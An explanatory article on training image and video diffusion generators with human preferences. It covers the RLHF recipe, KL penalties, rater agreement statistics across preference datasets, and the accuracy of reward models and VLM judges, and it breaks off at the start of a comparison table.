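# Training Image and Video Generators on Human Preferences

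## What does it mean to train an image or video generator on human preferences?

Preference training adjusts a working generative model using records of which outputs people liked better. Developers first used it widely on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to generators that turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture or a short video.

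An image or video generator is first trained to produce images that resemble those in a very large captioned collection, but resemblance is only loosely connected to what a user wants. A generator can match its training data well and still draw three dogs for a prompt that specifies two, or draw the right two dogs in an ugly picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most people who use these models care about perceived quality or some other practical goal, and the original training objective measures neither. Human comparisons supply some of this missing information.

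*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), reports that Stability AI used preference training on the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used image generator. The survey also counted papers in July 2025 and found that 98% of alignment studies concerned language models and 2% image-style generators. Most of the ideas therefore come from text, so it makes sense to start with the text version.

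### The recipe from language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that followed instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

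Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and the team broke each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team then used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people prefer.

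In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without new human labels, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

The step from choices to scores needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 at

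P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2))).

If the model scores two outputs 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that the first output wins 69% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the rater picked the first output, the penalty is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picked the second, the penalty is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the scores move further because the model had given that choice a lower probability.

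The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also allows only one score per output, so an image that half the raters like and half dislike gets the same score as one that everybody is undecided about.

### What the KL penalty does

A language model trained only to raise its score would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement-learning stage, the reference model, and charged the trained model for moving away from it. The charge is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the trained model's own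 outputs. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

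This objective has an exact solution, which the later methods rely on again and again. For a prompt x and an output y, the ideal trained model is

p_new(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result is the reference distribution with every output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two images, and their rewards are again 1.2 and 0.4. With β = 1, the ideal model produces the better one exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as often. With β = 0.1 the factor is exp(8), roughly 3,000, and the worse image all but vanishes. With β = 10 it is 1.08, and hardly anything has changed.

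If the reference model gives an output zero probability, that output keeps zero probability at any β. In the ideal case, then, preference training reweights what the generator could already produce. The solution is also ideal only relative to the learned score r, and a small β gives that score more influence, including where it is wrong.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Nothing so far depends on the output being text, but the way image and video generators work creates difficulties. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a finished image or video in many small steps. The term here includes flow-matching models, a closely related design that *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as dominant in recent image and video generation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the main formulations are all built on a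 learned field of directions that carries noise to data, and the flow-matching version is the easiest to write down.

Training runs as follows. Take a real image x_0 and an equally large array of random noise ε, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε.

At t = 0 the mix is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mix moves in a straight line from one to the other, and its direction of change is ε − x_0. This is the velocity. The network receives x_t, the time t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity; training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. For one pixel with value 0.8 and noise −0.4, the mix at t = 0.25 is 0.5 and the velocity is −1.2. Stepping back by 0.25 along that velocity gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the original pixel. (In practice x_0 is usually a compressed encoding of the image, which saves computation, and for video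 it covers all the frames together.)

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in a series of denoising steps, each of which subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity. A single large step would produce a blur, because the network cannot predict from pure noise which image will result, so the prediction with the least squared error points to an average of all the images that fit the prompt. A small step in that direction sets a rough layout, which gives the network more information for the next prediction, and detail appears in the later steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator in Liu and colleagues' experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

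Older diffusion models usually predict the noise instead of the velocity. Their samplers often add a little fresh randomness at every step, so each step draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the network's prediction. The standard flow-matching sampler, by contrast, is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the image.

Nearly all of these systems also use a trick at sampling time. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without the conditioning information (a class label in their case, a prompt in text-to-image models) by blanking it out at random during training. At each denoising step the sampler then runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

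guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt.

At w = 0 this is the ordinary model. Larger values push the sample away from what the network would have generated without a prompt, which improves individual images but makes the set of images less varied. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, as *Generative Models* (2026) recounts. Guidance involves no human judgement and doesn't change the network's weights, but it achieves some of what preference training is meant to achieve, with a similar loss of variety. A fair comparison of a generator before and after preference training must therefore account for the guidance used in each case.

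### Where the recipe stops fitting

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole reply and takes almost no computation. For example, if a reply's three tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply had probability 0.09.

A diffusion model offers no such product for the probability of a finished image. With a random sampler, the probability of one complete path from noise to image is easy to compute as a product of Gaussian steps. But infinitely many paths can end in the same image, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) note in *DPOK* that this integral has no known closed form. Unlike a text reply, which contains every decision that led to it, an image does not show which path produced it. A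 deterministic sampler removes the sum over paths but requires calculating how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of images. Liu and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation for routine use in training.

Only the last stage of the recipe, reinforcement learning, breaks. Supervised fine-tuning still works because it can reuse the squared-error loss. Collecting preference pairs still works too, and so does fitting a reward model, since the Bradley-Terry formula contains scores and no generator probabilities. In the last stage, however, the KL penalty compares an output's probability under two models, and the standard reinforcement-learning update raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. Both require the output's probability, which the generator does not readily give.

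Other differences are matters of degree. An image generator receives its reward only when the image is finished. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model also scored complete replies, but half a reply is readable text, whereas a half-denoised image is largely static. This makes it hard to work out which of the many steps contributed to the final score. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this credit-assignment problem as severe.

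Images are also continuous, which could allow a more direct training method than text does. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a small change in the language model does not smoothly change the reply. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason for using reinforcement learning. Pixels do change smoothly, so in principle one can differentiate the reward model's score with respect to the image and carry the gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. Fan and colleagues decided against this for large generators because the long chain of steps takes too much memory and can be numerically unstable.

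A program can check only a few visual qualities. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. For counting, their reward is one minus the relative error, so an image with three dogs scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. They also compared the lettering in an image with the text the prompt specified. Black and colleagues used file size, which is easy to measure but which hardly anyone wants to optimize. No comparable test exists for whether a face looks natural or a composition is pleasing, so the training signal for those qualities has to come from people or from a model that learned from people.

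### From the first attempt to the present methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, were among the first to train an image generator on human feedback. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate about 27,500 images from simple prompts that combined an object with a number, a colour or a background ("two green dogs in a city"). Labellers marked each image good or bad on its own, rather than comparing pairs. They marked 70% of the base model's images good for colour prompts, but only 34% for counting prompts.

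The team trained a reward model to predict the verdicts, then fine-tuned the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They left reinforcement learning for future work because of the tuning it requires. The weighting scheme formally also requires the image's probability, but the team used the usual denoising loss instead. Black and colleagues later objected that this substitution makes the method only a very rough way of raising the reward.

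The tuning still helped the generator follow prompts. On 120 test prompts, nine raters compared each set of images from the tuned model with a set from the original, and on half the comparisons at least seven of the nine judged the tuned model's images the better match to the prompt. But image quality fell, with some pictures oversaturated, and some prompts produced less varied results. Lee and colleagues also tried a much less demanding method, which was to draw 16 images from the original generator and keep the four that the reward model scored highest. By the same seven-vote standard, this beat the original generator's usual output on 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The tuned model did modestly better than this selection method at matching the prompt (winning 20% of comparisons to 10%) but clearly worse on quality (3% to 20%). The reward model had evidently learned something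 useful, and much of the loss in quality came from the way the team trained the generator on it.

Lee and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2023, and later work addressed both halves. In April 2023, *ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model trained on 136,892 compared pairs of images. In May, Black and colleagues' DDPO applied reinforcement learning to the individual denoising steps, whose probabilities can be computed exactly, and Fan and colleagues' DPOK did much the same with an added KL penalty. Diffusion-DPO followed in late 2023. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) credits it as the first method to train a diffusion model directly on preference pairs with the technique Rafailov and colleagues had devised for text. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO brought reinforcement learning to flow-matching models by making their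 sampler random. *DanceGRPO* (2025), from the same month, covered diffusion and flow-matching models for both images and video. In September 2025, *DiffusionNFT* (2025) eliminated probability estimates and reported up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. By October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) was describing reinforcement learning after the initial training as the current era of diffusion models.

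## What do people judge reliably when they compare images?

All of these methods depend on human choices, and people who compare the same two images often choose differently. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, some from taste, and some from questions with no clear answer. A reward model receives only the choices, so the amount of agreement among people limits what it can learn.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

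Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgement. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but two people who paid no attention would also agree on some cases. Suppose two raters check 100 images for deformed hands, and each marks 90 as fine and 10 as deformed. If they did this at random, they would on average both say "fine" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both say "deformed" on 1%, for a total of 82% agreement. If they actually agree on 85%, that is only 3 percentage points more than expected by chance.

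Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the example, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Cohen's version covers two raters, and a variant called Fleiss' kappa covers more. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

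α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the ratings among the images. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a rating scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

When raters choose between two images and each side wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement of 65% is only 0.30 after correcting for chance.

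Both statistics depend on the images as well as on the raters. If all the images are about equally good, small differences between raters have a large effect. *LogiStory* (2026), a study of systems that illustrate stories, had 30 people rate the output of eight methods and found an alpha of 0.60 for aesthetic appeal. With only four of the methods, whose images looked less alike, alpha rose to 0.86. It is therefore more informative to compare these statistics within a study than between studies.

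### Who labelled the main datasets

*ImageReward* hired annotators through a professional labelling company. For each prompt, an annotator rated four to nine images on their match to the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and then ranked them. Written guidance covered what to do when the criteria conflicted, and inspectors double-checked every annotation. On 778 image pairs used to measure agreement, annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so these rates are about 0.31 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

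This level of agreement limits how accurately anything can predict a single vote. If a share q of people prefers the more popular image in a pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 65.3% when q is about 0.78. Even a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match one annotator's vote only about 78% of the time. The limit is lower if people agree more on some pairs than on others.

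*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset, HPDv2, with 798,090 choices. The team employed 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers, none with special training in art. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test. The team sometimes hired people whose rankings differed from the checkers' if they could explain their decisions. The team had ChatGPT rewrite many of the users' prompts because they often contained contradictory style words that confused labellers.

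In HPDv2, raters generally agreed less when the two images came from models closer in quality. Agreement can be measured only in the test set, where ten people ranked each group of images, because only one person ranked each group in the training set. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, and the other from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. This drop matters for preference training because the candidates for a prompt often come from a single generator, so many of the comparisons are close.

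Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the judgments in *Pick-a-Pic* from the people who wrote the prompts. The team built a free web app in which a user enters a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image, and the user chooses again. The team also tried showing four images and removing the tie option, but showing two images and allowing ties gave better agreement and kept users more engaged. The version they used for training had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users.

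Outsiders, whom the team called human experts, found these choices hard to predict. They scored 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8% because ties earned partial credit. That put the outsiders only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect prediction. They also didn't know what the user had in mind, so part of the gap reflects missing information rather than different taste. Repeated prompts are another weakness of Pick-a-Pic. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times account for 34.9% of its examples.

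HPDv3, the successor to HPDv2, relies on larger panels. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, and the artists reached 80% convergence. Prospective annotators then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main collection, and the team trained its reward model only on pairs with more than 95% confidence, though the paper elsewhere mentions a 90% agreement threshold. Another part of the data has labels directly from users of the image generator Midjourney instead of a panel.

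### What filtering does to an agreement figure

If confidence in HPDv3 means the share of annotators who chose the same image, its 95% threshold admits only unanimous pairs, since even one dissenter among 19 lowers the share to 94.7%. Nine people choosing at random would be unanimous on only 0.4% of pairs, so unanimity is good evidence of a real difference between the images. But the threshold also excludes close calls and matters of taste, so a reward model that uses the remaining pairs is trained on few examples of either.

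Ma and colleagues also report average convergence of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. "Convergence" is probably a different statistic from agreement, because pairs that all passed a 95% threshold cannot average 76.5%, and 59.9% is lower than every agreement figure Wu and colleagues gave for pairs of models in HPDv2. HPDv3 also includes high-quality photographs and newer generators alongside the older ones, and a wider range of quality raises agreement even if the annotators are no more careful.

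Filtering has a larger effect in a benchmark for automatic judges. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.3% agreement for image generation. To remove easy pairs, the team first had nine vision-language models judge each pair in both orders, and dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then rated their preference between the two images in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale.

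The team next discarded pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority verdict was a tie. About half of the pairs remained. The 95.3% figure applies to those pairs and excludes ties.

Removing easy pairs lowers agreement, and removing disputed pairs raises it almost automatically. If three people tossed coins instead of looking at the images, they would be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs, and keeping only those pairs would give 100% agreement. The annotators here clearly did better than chance, and a benchmark for judges needs questions with clear answers. But the 95.3% figure doesn't estimate how often people agree about images from current generators. The large share of pairs that the team discarded is better evidence of that.

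### Which criteria hold up

Raters agree best on things they can point to, such as a misspelt word, a missing object or a deformed hand. Even then, the wording of the question has a large effect. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried two versions of a questionnaire on 200 images, half of them generated and half real photographs. One version asked about overall quality with generic labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described degrees of match to the caption more exactly. For visible defects, *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared an overall score with a digital brush that raters used to mark the faulty regions. Krippendorff's alpha rose in every case:

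| Criterion | General question | Specific question | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.07 | 0.26 | Otani and colleagues |
| Realism | 0.18 | 0.39 | Otani and colleagues |
| Visible defects | 0.39 | 0.82 | *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* |

The 0.82 comes from only 30 prompts, chosen because they often cause defects, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89. The figure measures agreement on how much of the image is faulty, so two raters who marked equally large areas in different places would count as agreeing.

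The most detailed evidence on prompt fidelity comes from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2024), which collected about 108,000 annotations of images from four generators, using four question formats. On prompts designed to test particular skills, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.70 to 0.75 when they answered separate questions about the prompt's content and 0.67 to 0.72 when they assessed the prompt word by word. A single rating of the whole image gave 0.56 to 0.59. Side-by-side comparison, the format closest to a preference pair, averaged 0.49. One likely reason is that raters have little to choose between when both images satisfy the prompt equally well.

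The format can also change which model scores lowest. On prompts from existing datasets, the study's version of Google's Imagen had the lowest average under the single rating, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest under the separate questions.

Some prompts are hard to judge in any format. Wiles and colleagues cite a prompt for a bottle of Irn-Bru, which raters can judge only if they know the Scottish soft drink, and one for "a futuristic sculpture", which could look like almost anything. When they kept only the prompts on which raters had agreed fairly well in the other formats, side-by-side agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.54, so hard-to-judge prompts account for only a small part of the disagreement.

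In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) applied the piece-by-piece approach to 40,000 images from 20 generators. GPT-4 split each of 4,000 prompts into elements, and annotators marked whether each element matched the image. They also recorded the type and location of structural defects, such as those in faces, hands and limbs, and rated the overall match on a five-point scale. Three people rated each image, and if their scores differed by two or more points, the team collected more ratings, up to six in total.

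On 75% of images, the overall ratings differed by less than one point. This figure is not corrected for chance, which would also put many ratings close together because the scores bunch towards the middle of the scale. The extra ratings make the average steadier but don't show which of the original raters was right.

Agreement on prompt fidelity also depends on where the prompts come from. Using the more specific questionnaire and screened raters, Otani and colleagues found an alpha of 0.48 for captions of everyday photographs and 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with rare words, misspellings and long descriptions.

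In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) found a similar drop for overall preference. Their raters compared two grids of eight images as if choosing between two designers' sketches for a presentation. Fleiss' kappa was 0.57 for short photo captions and 0.58 for long ones, but 0.33 for prompts that real users had typed into a public demo. All three raters gave the same answer on 61.8% of the long captions and 28.5% of the users' prompts. Ignoring the difference between "much better" and "somewhat better" raised the lowest kappa only to 0.41. The team suspects that users' prompts more often specify a mood, a style or a level of quality. If so, tests on plain captions overstate how reliable preferences are in ordinary use.

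People agree fairly well when they judge rendered text. For *TextCanvasBench*, a benchmark of images that contain a lot of writing, Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students score 900 images, with three ratings per image. For English prompts, alpha was 0.78 for well-formed letters, 0.76 for correct wording, 0.72 for meaning and 0.62 for layout and style. For Chinese prompts, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, and layout and style again scored lowest. Raters were told to ignore personal taste and judged layout only against explicit requests in the prompt, which probably raised their agreement on it. The nine generators also differed widely, from getting almost none of the wording right to getting most of it right, which raises alpha on every criterion.

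Aesthetic judgement is less reliable. In LogiStory, it had the lowest alpha of the four criteria, while narrative causality reached 0.82 on the same images. Alpha for aesthetics later rose to 0.86, which shows that people can agree on beauty when the differences are large. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), raters often answered "Not Relevant" on style when the prompt didn't specify one.

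### Experts, paid crowds and volunteers

The word "expert" means little in this literature. The human experts in Kirstain et al. were the researchers' own friends and colleagues. Wu et al. list their annotators as experts in a table comparing datasets but describe them as average in the text. HPDv3's 20 artists do have relevant training, but their 80% convergence on 600 pairs doesn't show that training helps, because the paper reports no results from ordinary raters on the same pairs.

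In ImageReward, researchers and annotators judged the same images, and the researchers agreed with each other more often than the annotators did. But the reported variation in the researchers' agreement rate was 11.1 percentage points, about twice the gap between the two groups' rates. The researchers had also designed the labelling scheme, so they may have agreed more because they shared an understanding of its rules.

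The evidence on paid crowds is clearer. Otani and colleagues gave the same task to differently screened groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Among adults with a long record of approved work, agreement (alpha) was only 0.11 for realism and 0.10 for match to the prompt. Restricting the group to English-speaking countries raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. Workers with "Masters" status, which the platform grants for good performance, reached 0.53 and 0.44.

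The least screened group also worked fastest and gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 3.81 out of 5 for realism, while the Masters gave them 2.65. Both groups rated real photographs above 4.5. Careless rating therefore added noise and also made the generated images seem much closer to photographs than attentive raters judged them to be.

Raters can still disagree when attention checks are used. In *CROC* (2025), a benchmark for automatic measures of how well images match text, workers on the platform Prolific had a median agreement (alpha) of 0.404 over 26 batches, with individual batches ranging from −0.05 to 0.656. Three in-house annotators reached 0.604 on a subset. On a separate, human-labelled part of the benchmark, three annotators reached 0.957. Careful raters help, but clear answers seem to matter at least as much.

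Volunteers know what they wanted from the prompt, which gives them an advantage over both experts and crowds. But each choice in Pick-a-Pic comes from one person in the middle of using the app, and no one else checks it. An unusual choice could reflect an unstated intention or a stray click, and the record doesn't show which.

### How often do papers report agreement?

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included any human evaluation, only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how much the raters agreed. Without this information, readers can miss serious errors. When the team collected 60 ratings for each of a small set of images and repeatedly drew small samples of those ratings, Stable Diffusion's output sometimes appeared to match the captions better than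 the real photographs did.

Reporting has improved in at least one part of the field, the work on evaluation. Gecko, CROC, TextCanvasBench and the study of image grids all give chance-corrected figures. One would expect such care in evaluation work, though, and it doesn't show that reporting has improved in papers introducing new generators. Reporting is still patchy among preference datasets. Ma and colleagues' comparison of six of them lists a convergence figure for only two, HPDv2 and their own.

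In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, only one rater judged each pair, so the team calculated alpha across the ratings each generator received, as a stand-in for agreement on individual pairs. A high alpha there means that different people tended to rate a generator's images similarly. It can't show whether two people would have made the same choice on the same pair.

### What a single overall vote hides

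Most preference datasets reduce all these criteria to one choice. Suppose a prompt asks for two boats on a river. One image is beautiful but shows the boats incorrectly, and the other is plain but accurate. Two raters may agree on both facts and still vote for different images because one cares more about beauty and the other about accuracy. In the dataset, their disagreement looks the same as one caused by carelessness. Raters may also choose the same image for different reasons, one for its lighting and the other because the alternative has a distorted hand, and the dataset records only that they agreed.

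In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three annotators score each of 918,315 image pairs separately on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. They then used these scores to test existing reward models trained on overall votes. The model trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted aesthetic preferences correctly 71% of the time, but preferences on detail only 57%. They conclude that the criteria are not all strongly correlated, so a gain on one can come at the expense of another.

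Separate scores help only if training uses them. ImageReward's annotators rated each image's match to the prompt and its fidelity before ranking the images, but its reward model learned from the rankings. HPDv3's annotators considered aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence, and then made one choice. A reward model trained on such choices learns to give higher scores to whatever the winning images have in common. If images with correct hands also tend to have warmer colours, the model can learn to reward warmer colours.

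## How are human choices turned into a reward score, and how accurate is the score?

Developers of the reward models in common use start with a network that already relates images to text, then train it on preference pairs to match people's choices. Accuracy depends a lot on which network they start with and how they derive a score from it.

### Scorers built on CLIP and BLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and OpenAI trained them so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. Kirstain and colleagues kept this structure for PickScore, the reward model they trained on Pick-a-Pic. For a prompt x and an image y, the score is

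s(x, y) = T × (text vector of x · image vector of y),

where the dot is an inner product and T is a learned scaling factor. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two images into predicted probabilities q_1 and q_2, and training minimizes the KL divergence between the recorded choice p and the prediction:

loss = p_1 log(p_1 / q_1) + p_2 log(p_2 / q_2).

If the user picked the first image, p is (1, 0) and the loss is −log q_1, the same as for language models. For a tie, p is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss is zero if the two scores are equal. Because a few prompts dominate Pick-a-Pic, the team gave less weight to examples whose prompts occurred more often. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

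Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on the HPDv2 choices with the same structure and loss. *ImageReward* instead starts from BLIP, which combines image and text features, and adds a small network that turns them into one score. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in a ranking. On the team's test set, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP reached 63.0%. Increasing the training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 added only two points, which is unsurprising because the annotators themselves agreed on 65.3% of pairs.

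As with any Bradley-Terry score, only the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt is meaningful, so none of the three scorers can show whether a dog picture is better than a landscape made for a different prompt.

### Scorers built on vision-language models

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images. The model takes an image and its prompt, and a small network on top produces a score in the form of a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. The predicted probability that a person prefers one image to another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both images' curves.

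Suppose the two means differ by 2. With no spread, the model predicts that the first image wins 88% of the time, and the penalty is 2.13 if the rater chose the second. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 73% and the penalty to about 1.30. A wide spread makes the model less confident on pairs whose labels are unreliable.

This loss raised accuracy on HPDv3's test set only slightly, from 76.3% with the ordinary loss to 76.9%, perhaps because the team's 95% filter had already removed most of the doubtful labels. The base network mattered more. Accuracy was 66.3% with the smaller, two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and 63.5% with CLIP. On three older test sets, the smaller Qwen model did worse than CLIP, so a vision-language model is not always the better base. Training the final model took 48 GPUs and 1.5 million pairs.

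*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, a model that outputs its judgments as text. Given an instruction, a caption and one or two images, it produces a rating or a sentence stating which image is better. It is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss for language models, applied only to the words of the answer. The team assembled about 236,000 samples from existing datasets. About 69,000 concern generated images, and the rest concern video or answers to questions about pictures. The team kept each dataset's rating scale, so the meaning of a rating of 4 depends on the instruction that came with the image.

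### Adding up yes-or-no answers

None of these scores shows why an image did well. *VisionReward* (2024) describes a model that does. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about an image, and each answer becomes a number x_i. The reward is a weighted sum,

r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_N x_N.

To find the weights, the team took pairs of images that people had compared, subtracted one image's answers from the other's, and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score restricted to a weighted sum of answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a weight of 0.8 on well-formed hands means an image with good hands beats an otherwise identical one 69% of the time.

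A rubric reward is computed from the answers to explicit yes-or-no questions about the output. Anyone can read its weights and see which answers lowered an image's score. But a plain sum gives a fault the same weight in every picture, regardless of how much it matters to the prompt, and a fault that no question covers doesn't lower the score.

### Judges that need no preference training

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can prompt a general-purpose vision-language model, such as GPT-5, to score or compare generated outputs. A model used this way is called a VLM judge. It can rate one image at a time, compare two, or pick the best of a group. A rating from 1 to 10 is often too coarse to separate similar images. If the developer can access the model's probabilities, the log-odds of it answering "first" rather than "second" when comparing two images give a finer measure.

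The quality of such a judge depends partly on its instructions, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) presents a way to write them automatically. For each pair in a small human-labelled set, a VLM writes five candidate rubrics that explain why people preferred the winner. A separate step checks whether each rubric leads to the same choice people made. The system revises rubrics that fail and discards those that keep failing. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into a single organized rubric, which becomes part of the judge's instructions.

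No network weights change in this process. During generator training, the judge applies the rubric to two images, and the winner receives a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. A narrow win therefore earns the same reward as a clear one.

### Accuracy on images from newer generators

Hu and colleagues tested scorers and judges on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. They showed the VLM judges each pair in both orders and counted both verdicts, so a judge that always picked the first image would score 50%. The last two rows of the table come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

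| Scorer or judge | Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, trained on preferences | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, trained on preferences | 54.7% |
| PickScore | CLIP, trained on preferences | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | VLM, trained on preferences | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | VLM, trained on preferences | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 74.4% |
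| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted judge | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted judge with rubric | 78.9% |

ImageReward and HPSv2, which many papers have used to train or evaluate generators, do little better than chance here. UnifiedReward beats the model it started from by 9.4 points, so preference training does help. But a larger general-purpose model with a good prompt beats all the specialized scorers in the table.

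Rubrics added 3.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.2 for GPT-5 and 5.1 for the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The last gain may partly reflect a low baseline, since the rubric team measured 57.6% for that model without rubrics and Hu and colleagues had measured 59.4%. Even the best result is well below the 95.3% agreement among the benchmark's annotators, although filtering out disputed pairs raised that figure.

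### Why scorers do best on their own datasets

The same scorers look much better in the papers that introduced them. Ma and colleagues tested four of them on four datasets:

| Scorer | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
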